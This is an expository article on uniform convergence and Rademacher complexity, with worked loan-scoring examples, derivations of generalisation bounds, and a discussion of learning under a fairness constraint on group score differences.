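# Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity for learning under fairness constraints

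## What are the true loss, the empirical loss and the gap between them?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits a sample of data will also work on new data from the same source. One of its central ideas is uniform convergence, which means that sample averages are close to population averages simultaneously for every rule the learner could have chosen. Rademacher complexity measures how well a collection of rules can match random noise, and one can use it to calculate how much data uniform convergence needs. Statisticians developed both ideas for ordinary prediction error, and researchers have since applied them to learners under a fairness constraint, such as a cap on the difference between two groups' average scores. Such a learner checks its accuracy and fairness on the sample, and using it on people outside the sample requires a reason to expect both to hold there.

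### A lender's problem

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and existing debts, and y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. We assume that these pairs come from a population distribution D, which the lender cannot see. The lender has a sample of m past loans, which we assume are independent draws from D.

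A predictor h turns x into a number in [0,1], which the lender reads as the probability of repayment. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) scores a single prediction, from 0 for a perfect one to 1 for the worst possible. The absolute difference |h(x) − y| will do: if the lender predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.2 when the applicant repays and 0.8 when the applicant defaults. For a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1, the average loss is just its error rate. There are two averages to keep apart:

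True loss: L(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from D

Empirical loss: L̂(h) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the m loans in the sample

The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h). When it is positive, the predictor looked better on the past loans than it really is.

The lender must also choose a set of predictors to consider, called the hypothesis class H. It might contain every scorecard that adds up points for ten yes-or-no questions. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM, "risk" being an older word for expected loss) then picks the predictor ĥ in H with the lowest empirical loss. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, splits the shortfall of ĥ against the best conceivable predictor into two parts. The approximation error is the difference in true loss between the best member of H and the best predictor of any kind, and more data does not reduce it.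 The estimation error is the difference in true loss between ĥ and the best member of H. It depends on the gap between true and empirical loss, and a larger sample can shrink it.

The assumption about D limits what a bound can cover. For example, a lender learns about repayment only for people it lent to, so D describes those people, and no bound based on this sample covers the applicants it previously rejected.

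### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose the lender buys a finished scorecard from another company and tests it on its own m loans. The scorecard existed before anyone looked at these loans, so its m losses are independent numbers in [0,1] with mean L(h), and L̂(h) is an ordinary sample average. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded how far such an average can stray:

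P( |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

The proof first bounds deviations in one direction. Let S be the sum of the m losses minus its mean. For any s > 0, the event S ≥ mε is the same as exp(sS) ≥ exp(smε), so by Markov's inequality its probability is at most E[exp(sS)] / exp(smε). Because the losses are independent, the expectation is a product of m factors, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because the losses lie in [0,1]. The probability is therefore at most exp(ms²/8 − smε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

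With 1,000 loans, the chance that the empirical loss is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2 · exp(−5), or about 1.3 per cent. It is often more convenient to fix the failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) in size. At δ = 0.05 this limit is 0.043 for 1,000 loans and 0.014 for 10,000. So if a scorecard has an average loss of 0.20 on 1,000 loans, its true loss is between about 0.16 and 0.24, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The calculation uses the range of the loss but not the shape of D. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequalities, which nobody improved on until Talagrand did in 1995, according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004).

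### A predictor chosen after seeing the data

ERM evaluates every predictor in H on the sample and chooses the one with the lowest empirical loss, ĥ. The argument above holds for a scorecard fixed in advance, but not for ĥ, because changing a single loan in the sample can change which predictor is chosen, and with it all m losses. The losses of ĥ are therefore not independent, and the expectation no longer splits into a product.

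Yaser Abu-Mostafa, in a lecture at Caltech, makes the point with coins. Toss a fair coin ten times and the chance of ten heads is about 0.1 per cent. Toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each and the chance that at least one of them comes up all heads is about 63 per cent. (It is nearer 62 if one uses the exact 1/1024.)

We can turn a coin into a predictor by tossing it once for every possible applicant and recording "repays" for heads and "defaults" for tails. In a large population, such a predictor is wrong about half the time. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 of these predictors on ten past loans. At least one will probably predict all ten correctly, and ERM will then choose a predictor with an empirical loss of 0 but a true loss of about 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each predictor on its own, since each had only a tiny chance of predicting all ten loans correctly, but ERM selects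 a predictor that did.

The standard repair is the union bound, which is the observation that the probability of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If H is finite, with |H| members, then

P( some h in H has |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H| · exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H has a gap no larger than

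ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, which makes large classes surprisingly cheap. At δ = 0.05:

| Predictors in H | Bound on the gap with 1,000 loans | Loans sufficient for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | 3,501 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.110 | 4,883 |

Making the class a thousand times larger requires about 1,380 more loans. For the lender with ten loans and 1,000 coin-flip predictors, the formula allows a gap of 0.73. A bound this loose is nearly useless, but it should be loose given what happened to that lender.

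The union bound only slightly overstates the gap for coin-flip predictors. If a lender tests a million of them on 1,000 loans, the luckiest will typically get about 42 per cent of the loans wrong. Its empirical loss is then about 0.08 below its true loss of 0.5, while the bound allows a gap of 0.094. The two figures are close because coin-flip predictors make their mistakes almost independently of one another. In real classes, the predictors' mistakes are far from independent. Two scorecards that differ by one point in the weight on income agree about nearly everybody, so if one looks too good on the sample, the other will too, yet the union bound counts them as two separate chances of failure. If the weights can be any real numbers, H is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

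### What a uniform gap buys

Uniform convergence is the property that the union bound delivers for finite classes: with high probability, |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once, with ε shrinking towards zero as m grows. It matters because it justifies ERM. Let h* be the predictor in H with the lowest true loss, and suppose the gap is at most ε across the class. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε, because the gap is at most ε for every predictor, including ĥ

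L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε, because ĥ has the lowest empirical loss in H

L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε, because the gap is at most ε for h* as well

So the true loss of ERM is at most 2ε worse than that of the best predictor in the class. Only ĥ needs the uniform guarantee. Because h* does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor is enough for it. Bach notes that the argument still works when optimisation is imperfect. If the software finds a predictor whose empirical loss is within some amount of the minimum, that amount is added to the bound.

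With a million scorecards and 3,501 loans, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that ERM's choice has a true loss within 0.10 of the best scorecard's. To reduce that margin to 0.05, the lender needs ε = 0.025, which requires 14,004 loans.

Numbers like these describe sample complexity, which Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, define as the smallest sample size at which the learner's chance of missing the target by ε or more is at most δ, whatever the distribution. They assume that some member of the class gets every label right, which no lender can assume. The term usually means a number of examples that a proof shows to be sufficient, which may be far more than the learner needs. Koltchinskii and Panchenko also note that a bound that has to hold for all distributions often gives a poor estimate of the sample size needed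 for the distribution at hand.

ε is the inaccuracy the lender will tolerate, and δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. This probability is over samples, not applicants. If 100 lenders each drew their own sample at δ = 0.05, we would expect the guarantee to fail for at most about five of them, and no lender could tell from its own sample whether it was one of those. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra loans than improving accuracy. In the example with a million scorecards and a gap of 0.05, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about 780 extra loans, while halving ε quadruples the total number required.

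### Adding a constraint

Now suppose the lender must also meet a fairness constraint, under which the average predicted probability of repayment may differ between two groups of applicants by at most 0.05. The lender cannot compute the population averages, so it computes them on its sample, discards every scorecard that exceeds the limit there, and picks the remaining one with the lowest empirical loss. This procedure is constrained ERM. A predictor is feasible on the sample if its sample difference is within the limit, and feasible in the population if its true difference is. The chosen scorecard is feasible on the sample but may not respect the limit for next year's applicants.

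As in the coin problem, some scorecards with a true difference of 0.08 will have a sample difference below 0.05 by luck, and they will pass. If fairness reduces accuracy in this population, scorecards whose true difference exceeds the limit will tend to have lower losses than scorecards that meet it. The search for low loss will then favour the ones that passed by luck.

Uniform convergence helps here too, provided that it holds for the measure of unfairness as well as the loss. If the sample difference is within ε of the population difference for every scorecard in H, then any scorecard that passes at 0.05 has a true difference of at most 0.05 + ε. The 2ε argument needs more care because its middle step compares ĥ with h* on the sample. The natural choice of h* is now the best predictor that satisfies the constraint in the population, and that predictor might fail the sample check. The usual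 remedy is to loosen the sample limit slightly. Fairness between similar individuals is also harder to analyse, because it compares people in pairs, and pairs that share a person are not independent.

### From Glivenko and Cantelli to Rademacher averages

Glivenko and Cantelli proved the first uniform result in 1933, when they showed that the empirical distribution function converges to the true one at all points simultaneously. For the lender, this means that the share of sampled applicants with income below t approaches the population share for every threshold t at once. Uniform convergence can therefore hold over an infinite class, even though a union bound over infinitely many thresholds would be useless.

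Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, ask the same question about classes of events. They begin with Bernoulli's theorem, which covers one event, and observe that many applications require judging a class of events from a single sample. To handle infinite classes, they count the distinct patterns of answers that the predictors can produce, rather than the predictors themselves. On m points, even an infinite class of yes-or-no predictors can produce only finitely many patterns. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern. If d is finite, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with m, and its logarithm can replace ln|H|. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, quote a sharper version in which the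 gap is at most a constant times √(d/m), plus a term for δ that they omit.

These bounds hold for every distribution, so they are too pessimistic for most of them. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, complains that dimension-based penalties often overestimate the real gap and so lead to "prohibitively large sample sizes". *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, raises the same objection. The alternative came from symmetrisation, which probabilists already used in their proofs. It replaces the gap with a sum in which each example carries a random plus or minus sign. Koltchinskii traces its use in this field to papers of 1981, 1982 and 1984, and he proposed computing the signed sum on the actual data. For classification, this amounts to giving the sample random labels and running ERM on them. If a class can fit random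 labels with small error, it is too large for the sample, whatever its dimension.

In *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005), Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson credit this idea to Koltchinskii, to Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi jointly, and to Mendelson. Bartlett and Mendelson then turned it into a general method, with rules for bounding the complexity of decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines from that of their simpler parts. They also showed that a single sample, with a single draw of the random signs, is enough to estimate the complexity accurately.

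## How does Rademacher complexity bound the gap?

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best predictor in a class can match random signs on m points. It replaces the union bound's count of predictors, which is no use when the class is infinite. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is twice the complexity plus the sampling error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single predictor.

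### The definition

Let F be a class of functions and z₁, …, z_m a sample of m points. Toss a fair coin for each point, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on this sample is

R̂(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

The supremum (sup) is the largest value over the class, or the least upper bound if no function reaches it. The expectation is over the coin tosses only, with the points held fixed. The expected Rademacher complexity, R(F), is the average of R̂(F) over all samples of size m from D. A lender could in principle compute R̂ from its own loans, but R depends on the unknown D.

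Because the supremum is inside the expectation, a different function may attain it for each string of signs. The table illustrates this for two applicants and predictors that output +1 for "repays" and −1 for "defaults". It gives the largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + σ₂h(x₂))/2 for each string and each of three classes.

| Signs | One predictor, always +1 | The two constant predictors | All four patterns |
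|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −, + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −, − | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

A single predictor agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees, so its complexity is 0. The opposite constant predictor matches the signs in the last row, so adding it raises the average to 1/2. A class with all four patterns can match any signs, so its complexity is 1, the maximum.

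For predictors with values ±1, the quantity inside the supremum equals 1 minus twice the share of signs that h gets wrong, so R̂(H) is 1 minus twice the average error rate of ERM on random labels. On two points, the better of the two constant predictors gets a quarter of random labels wrong on average, so the complexity is again 1/2. On 100 points, the two constants fit random labels much less well and their complexity drops to about 0.08, while a class that can produce every pattern of signs still has complexity 1.

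The generalisation gap is defined in terms of losses, so the theorem below uses the class of loss functions. From here on, F contains the function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(h(x), y) for each predictor h in H. When predictions and labels are ±1 and we measure the error rate, the loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant term 1/2 averages to zero when multiplied by the random signs. Multiplying a random sign by −y doesn't change its distribution, so the labels drop out too, and R̂(F) is half of R̂(H).

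### Deriving the bound

Let Δ be the largest amount by which any predictor looks better on the sample than it really is:

Δ = sup over h in H of [ L(h) − L̂(h) ]

The derivation first shows that Δ stays close to its mean, then bounds the mean. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover Δ, which is a supremum of averages and not itself an average. McDiarmid's inequality, published in 1989, does. Suppose that z₁, …, z_m are independent and that replacing zᵢ alone can change g(z₁, …, z_m) by at most cᵢ. Then for every t > 0,

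P( g − E[g] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ cᵢ² )

To prove it, we reveal the examples one at a time and track the expected value of g given those revealed so far. Revealing the i-th example changes this expectation by an amount with mean zero and a range of at most cᵢ, so it contributes a factor of at most exp(s²cᵢ²/8) to the expected exponential. The rest of the proof is the same as Hoeffding's.

Now replace one loan in the sample. Each empirical loss L̂(h) moves by at most 1/m, and the true losses do not move at all. If every number in a collection moves by at most 1/m, so does their supremum. Hence cᵢ = 1/m, the sum of the squares is 1/m, and

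P( Δ ≥ E[Δ] + t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²)

This is the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one predictor in one direction. With 1,000 loans, Δ exceeds its mean by more than 0.043 with probability at most 2.5 per cent, however large H is, so the size of H can affect the bound on Δ only through E[Δ].

The trouble with E[Δ] is that it contains the true loss, which depends on all of D. So imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′_m, independent of the first and from the same population. Textbooks call it a ghost sample, because the lender never collects it. Let L̂′(h) be the average loss of h on the ghost sample. Its expected value is L(h), so

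E[Δ] = E_S [ sup over h of E_S′ [ L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ] ] ≤ E_S,S′ [ sup over h of ( L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ) ]

The right side is at least as large as the left because it allows a new predictor for each ghost sample, while the left side uses one predictor that has to do well on average over all of them.

The random signs come in next. The difference L̂′(h) − L̂(h) is the average of the m terms f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ), where f is the loss function of h. Exchanging zᵢ and z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th term for every predictor at once. But the two loans are independent draws from the same population, so the exchange does not alter the distribution of the pair of samples, or the expected supremum. This holds for any set of exchanges, and so also if we toss a coin for each i to decide whether to exchange:

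E [ sup over h of ( L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ) ] = E [ sup over f of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ) ]

Finally, we bound the supremum of the sum by the sum of the suprema, which separates the ghost sample from the real one. The ghost term is R(F) by definition. The real term has −σᵢ in place of σᵢ, but σᵢ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so flipping its sign doesn't change its distribution, and this term is also R(F). Therefore E[Δ] ≤ 2R(F).

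The bound on the mean can be loose. Among the million coin-flip predictors on 1,000 loans from the previous section, the luckiest looks better than it is by about 0.08. The ghost sample raises this figure to about 0.11, because luck in either sample can now widen the gap, and splitting the supremum raises it to about 0.15. Adding the sampling term gives a bound of 0.20. The union bound is tighter for this class, at 0.094.

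### The two-sided theorem

The argument so far guards against predictors that look too good. To cover those that look too bad, we apply it to the negatives of the losses, whose complexity is the same because the signs are symmetric. *Rademacher complexity*, a chapter of lecture notes hosted by Binghamton University, and *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) both use this device. Allowing each direction a failure probability of δ/2 gives the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

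|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ 2R(F) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

If the loss class has complexity 0.02 with 10,000 loans, every gap is at most 0.04 + 0.014, or about 0.054, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The proof works for any f that depends on one example and lies between 0 and 1, even if f does not measure prediction error, so the same theorem can be applied to a constraint. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026), a study of learning under constraints, relies on vanishing Rademacher complexity for its convergence rates on both the objective and the constraint.

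How much does ERM lose against the best predictor in H? The Binghamton notes use the uniform bound in both directions and obtain 4R(F) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/m). Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that this is potentially wasteful. As with finite classes, only ĥ needs the uniform bound, and using Hoeffding's inequality for h* reduces the total to

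L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ 2R(F) + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m )

In the example with complexity 0.02, the guaranteed margin falls from 0.107 to 0.067.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization includes McDiarmid's inequality and the exchange of the two samples. It also states a condition that textbooks often omit, that the supremum over the class must be a proper random variable for its expectation to be defined. This may fail when the class is uncountable. The paper therefore proves the theorem first for countable classes, then extends it to classes with continuous parameters, provided that each function's value changes continuously with the parameters and a countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Scorecards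 with real weights that output a smooth probability meet these conditions, since rational weights can approximate the real ones. A scorecard with a cut-off needs a separate argument because its output jumps as the weights change.

### Computing the bound from the sample

R(F) is an average over samples the lender does not have. However, R̂(F) also moves by at most 1/m when we replace one loan, so it too stays close to its mean. We can handle both fluctuations together by applying McDiarmid's inequality to Δ − 2R̂(F). Its mean is at most 0, by the result above, and one loan can change it by at most 3/m. With the same treatment of the other direction, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

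|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ 2R̂(F) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

Every term on the right can now be computed from the sample, but the sampling term is three times as large. At δ = 0.05, it is 0.129 for 1,000 loans and 0.041 for 10,000.

Suppose a lender with 1,000 loans uses scorecards that output yes or no. The lender replaces the real outcomes with coin tosses, finds the scorecard with the fewest errors, and repeats this many times. If the best scorecard gets 45 per cent of the random labels wrong on average, then R̂(H) = 0.10 and R̂(F) = 0.05. The bound on the gap is 0.10 + 0.129, or about 0.23, which is a weak guarantee. More than half of the bound comes from the sampling term, 0.129.

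Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning* that finding the scorecard with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Imperfect optimisation is also more dangerous when estimating complexity than in ordinary ERM, where a known optimisation error adds to the bound. If the software misses the best fit to random labels, it underestimates the complexity, and the calculated bound may be false. People therefore usually work with formulas that bound R̂ from above for a particular kind of class.

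### Why the distribution matters

The VC dimension of a class is the same whatever the population, whereas its Rademacher complexity depends on the points that D actually produces.

For example, let H contain every possible yes-or-no rule. The lender's application form allows infinitely many different answers, so the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose that real applicants fall into only ten kinds, with 100 of each among 1,000 loans, and that applicants of the same kind fill in the form identically. Every rule must then treat all 100 applicants of a kind alike, so within each kind H fits random signs no better than the two constant predictors do on 100 points, and R̂(H) is about 0.08. If all 1,000 applicants fill in the form differently, H contains a matching rule for every string of signs, and R̂(H) is 1. The class and its VC dimension are the same in both cases, but the lender can learn from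 the first population and gets no useful bound for the second.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson want complexity estimates that can be computed from the sample, because a complexity that depends on D is of little use if calculating it requires knowing D. Bartlett and Mendelson show that for classification the Rademacher bound is never much worse than the VC-dimension bound and can be considerably better.

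The complexity does not depend on whether the class contains any good predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by adding an arbitrary fixed function to every member of a class. The complexity stays the same because the extra term is the same for all members and averages to 0 against the random signs. If the complexity is small, the lender can therefore rely on the empirical losses, but they may all be high.

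### Why papers disagree by factors of 2

Many authors put an absolute value inside the supremum:

R_abs(F) = E [ sup over f in F of |(1/m) · Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ)| ]

This amounts to adding the negative of every function to the class. If the negatives are already there, as with the two constant predictors, nothing changes. For a single ±1 predictor on two points, though, the complexity rises from 0 to 1/2. Losses are never negative, so a class of losses almost never contains its own negatives, and for such classes the two definitions usually disagree. The disagreement has a limit. For functions with values in [0,1],

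R(F) ≤ R_abs(F) ≤ 2R(F) + 1/√m

The second inequality follows from subtracting one member f₀ from every function in the class. The shifted class has the same R and contains the zero function, so its largest positive and largest negative correlations are both at least 0 in size. The larger is therefore at most their sum, which averages 2R(F). Adding f₀ back increases the bound by at most 1/√m.

Papers also differ in whether they divide by m or by m/2, and whether they measure the complexity of the predictors or of the losses. For example, *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) states the bound for the error rate with no factor of 2 because it uses the complexity of ±1 predictors, which is twice that of the losses. The last column of this table shows each version worked out for the two constant predictors on two points.

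| Source | Definition | Class measured | Complexity term in the bound | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 1/m, no absolute value | losses | 2R | 1/2 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/m, absolute value | ±1 predictors | R/2 | 1/2 |
| Gollakota and colleagues | 1/m, absolute value | ±1 predictors | R | 1/2 |
| Sonoda and colleagues | 1/m, absolute value | losses | 2R | 1 |

The first three rows are the same bound in different notation. The last is larger because it takes absolute values over a class of losses, but the absolute value also covers both directions at once, so the sampling term uses ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). Combining a complexity from one paper with a theorem from another requires checking all three conventions first.

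### The lower bound

So far we have only bounded the gap from above, which doesn't tell us whether a large complexity means a large gap. Desymmetrisation, which runs the symmetrisation argument backwards, shows that the complexity cannot be much larger than the gap.

Start from R_abs(F) and subtract from each f(zᵢ) its expected value E[f]. The part removed is E[f] times the average of the random signs. Since E[f] is at most 1 and the average sign has an expected size of at most 1/√m, this costs at most 1/√m. Next, write E[f] as the expected value of f on a ghost sample and move that expectation outside the supremum, which can only increase the total. What remains is a signed sum of the differences f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ), and the signs can go, because exchanging two loans changes nothing. The difference between the two sample averages is at most the gap on the first sample plus the gap on the second.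 Altogether,

R_abs(F) ≤ 2 · E [ sup over h of |L(h) − L̂(h)| ] + 1/√m

and so the expected largest gap is at least R_abs(F)/2 − 1/(2√m). Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin state the result with a slightly larger subtraction, √(ln 2 / 2m). If R_abs(F) is 0.10 with 10,000 loans, the expected largest gap lies between 0.045 and 0.20. McDiarmid's inequality keeps the gap on any one sample near this expectation, so a lender whose class has a high complexity should expect that some of its scorecards have badly misleading empirical losses.

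For bounded losses, the largest gap therefore tends to zero as m grows if and only if the complexity does. Uniform convergence requires a small complexity, up to a factor of about 4 and the 1/√m term.

Uniform convergence is not necessary for learning. If a class has one predictor that is always right and a vast number of others that are off by at least 0.3 on every loan, ERM picks the perfect predictor after a single loan, however misleading the others' empirical losses are. Ebtekar and colleagues list less artificial constructions in multiclass classification and high-dimensional linear regression where learning succeeds without uniform convergence, and the same issue arises for large neural networks.

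The predictor ERM chooses may do better than the largest gap suggests, even where uniform convergence holds. Unless the losses are all constant, R_abs(F) cannot shrink faster than 1/√m. But for squared loss, if some predictor in the class is always right, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin bound the true loss of ERM's choice by roughly the square of the class's worst-case complexity, up to logarithmic factors. For a simple class, this bound is close to 1/m. A lender cannot count on this faster rate, because no predictor is always right when some borrowers default for reasons that no application form records.

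Gollakota and colleagues showed that Rademacher complexity does determine what is learnable in a setting called testable learning. There, a learner may assume that the inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but must test this assumption on data. The test must accept if the assumption is true, and whenever it accepts, the learner must come within ε of the best predictor in the class. If R_abs of the ±1 predictors under the assumed distribution is at most ε/5 at sample size m, then m plus a constant times 1/ε² examples are enough. If R_abs is still at least 5ε at sample size M, the learner needs at least on the order of √M examples.

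The second result holds because the population might consist of just M points drawn from the assumed distribution, with random labels. A sample much smaller than √M will probably contain no repeated point, so the test cannot distinguish this population from the assumed one and has to accept. A class with high complexity contains a predictor that fits the random labels noticeably better than chance, but the learner has seen too few of those labels to find it.

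## How large is Rademacher complexity for common classes of predictor?

To use the main theorem, we need a number for the Rademacher complexity, and a few rules give upper bounds on it for common classes. With 10,000 examples, these bounds range from 0.01 for linear predictors with small weights to vacuous values far above 1 for some deep networks.

### Finite classes

On a fixed sample, all that matters about a predictor is its list of m outputs. Suppose that a class produces N different lists and that each list, treated as a vector, has length at most r. Massart's lemma is the bound

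R̂(H) ≤ r · √(2 ln N) / m

If the outputs lie in [−1,1], then r is at most √m and the bound becomes √(2 ln N / m).

Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2018), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, give a short proof. Let Z(h) be the signed sum Σ σᵢh(xᵢ). The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and a maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum, so for any s > 0

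exp( s · E[max Z(h)] ) ≤ E[ exp(s · max Z(h)) ] ≤ Σ E[ exp(s · Z(h)) ] ≤ N · exp(s²r²/2)

The last step splits each expectation into m factors and bounds each factor as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Taking logarithms gives E[max Z(h)] ≤ (ln N)/s + sr²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln N)/r, where it equals r√(2 ln N). Dividing by m gives the lemma.

For 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, the lemma's bound is 0.037. If the predictions are coin flips, the actual complexity is about 0.032, so the bound is fairly tight.

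The union bound is again tighter for a finite class. For 1,000 yes-or-no predictors at δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 0.023, while the Rademacher bound gives 0.051. Massart's lemma is useful for infinite classes because N counts distinct lists of outputs rather than predictors.

### VC dimension

Sauer's lemma limits the number of lists for yes-or-no predictors. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m ≥ d points, where e is about 2.718. Substituting this into Massart's lemma gives

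R(H) ≤ √( 2d · ln(em/d) / m )

Rules that approve an applicant if a weighted sum of ten features exceeds a cut-off have a VC dimension of 11. On 10,000 applicants, they can produce at most about 10³⁷ patterns of approvals and rejections, out of roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns. Their Rademacher complexity is at most 0.13, and the bound on the gap is about 0.145.

The chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* in the same textbook includes a lower bound. For any learning algorithm, there is a population on which, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's error rate exceeds the best in the class by more than √(d/320m). The dependence on √(d/m) is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are very different. To come within 0.01 of the best ten-feature rule at δ = 0.01, the lower bound implies that a learner needs at least about 340 examples,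 while the upper bound guarantees that about 4.3 million are enough.

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. For example, the class of rules that label a number t by the sign of sin(ωt) has one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension.

### Linear predictors and kernels

Now let H contain the predictors h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that the weight vector has length ‖w‖ at most B and every input has length ‖x‖ at most R. (R followed by brackets still means the complexity.) We start by moving the sum inside the inner product:

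m · R̂(H) = E_σ [ sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of ⟨w, Σ σᵢxᵢ⟩ ] = B · E_σ ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product is at most B times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ, and a w of length B pointing in the same direction attains this. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

( E_σ ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ )² ≤ E_σ ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[σᵢσⱼ] · ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ mR²

The cross terms vanish because two different signs are independent, so their product averages to zero. Taking the square root, multiplying by B and dividing by m gives

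R̂(H) ≤ (B/m) · √(Σ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ BR/√m

The signed sum is a random walk, so after m steps of length R it is typically about R√m from the start, not Rm. With B = R = 1 and m = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01. This bound is close to the true value when every input has length exactly 1, because Khintchine's inequality then shows that the complexity is at least 0.007.

The number of features does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through R. For example, an input with a hundred features, each between −1 and 1, can have a length of 10. Danica Sutherland's lecture notes, *Rademacher complexity*, point out that bounding the expected complexity requires only a limit on the average squared length of the inputs, so the bound also covers Gaussian inputs, which have no maximum length.

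The derivation uses only inner products, so it also works for kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of two inputs after a transformation that may produce infinitely many features. Support vector machines and similar methods use predictors that are linear in these features. As Bartlett and Mendelson show, one replaces ‖xᵢ‖² with k(xᵢ, xᵢ). The Gaussian kernel has k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so the bound is B/√m. Without the limit B, Gaussian-kernel predictors could fit any labels on any set of distinct inputs.

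### From predictors to losses

The contraction lemma turns a bound for the predictors into one for their losses. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant G in the prediction, then

R̂(F) ≤ G · R̂(H)

The proof replaces the loss by the prediction one example at a time. Write φ(h(x₁)) for the loss on the first example, fix the other signs, and let T(h) be the rest of the signed sum. Averaging over σ₁ = +1 and σ₁ = −1 gives

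½ · sup over h, h′ of [ φ(h(x₁)) − φ(h′(x₁)) + T(h) + T(h′) ]

The difference between the two losses is at most G · |h(x₁) − h′(x₁)|. Exchanging h and h′ doesn't affect T(h) + T(h′), so we can assume that h(x₁) ≥ h′(x₁) and drop the absolute value. This leaves the same average with G · h(x₁) in place of the loss on the first example. Repeating the step for each example proves the lemma. The argument allows a different loss function for each example, so the loss can depend on the label.

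The absolute loss has G = 1, and the squared loss has G = 2 when predictions and labels lie in [0,1]. Bartlett and Mendelson's version has an additional factor of 2 because their definition uses absolute values.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans and linear scores with B = R = 1, clips each score to [0,1], and measures the absolute loss. Clipping, like the absolute loss, is Lipschitz with constant 1, so R(F) is at most 0.01. At δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.0136, or about 0.034, for all the infinitely many predictors in the class. For 1,000 arbitrary predictors, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity alone by 0.037. The linear class has a smaller bound because its predictors resemble one another, which arbitrary predictors need not do.

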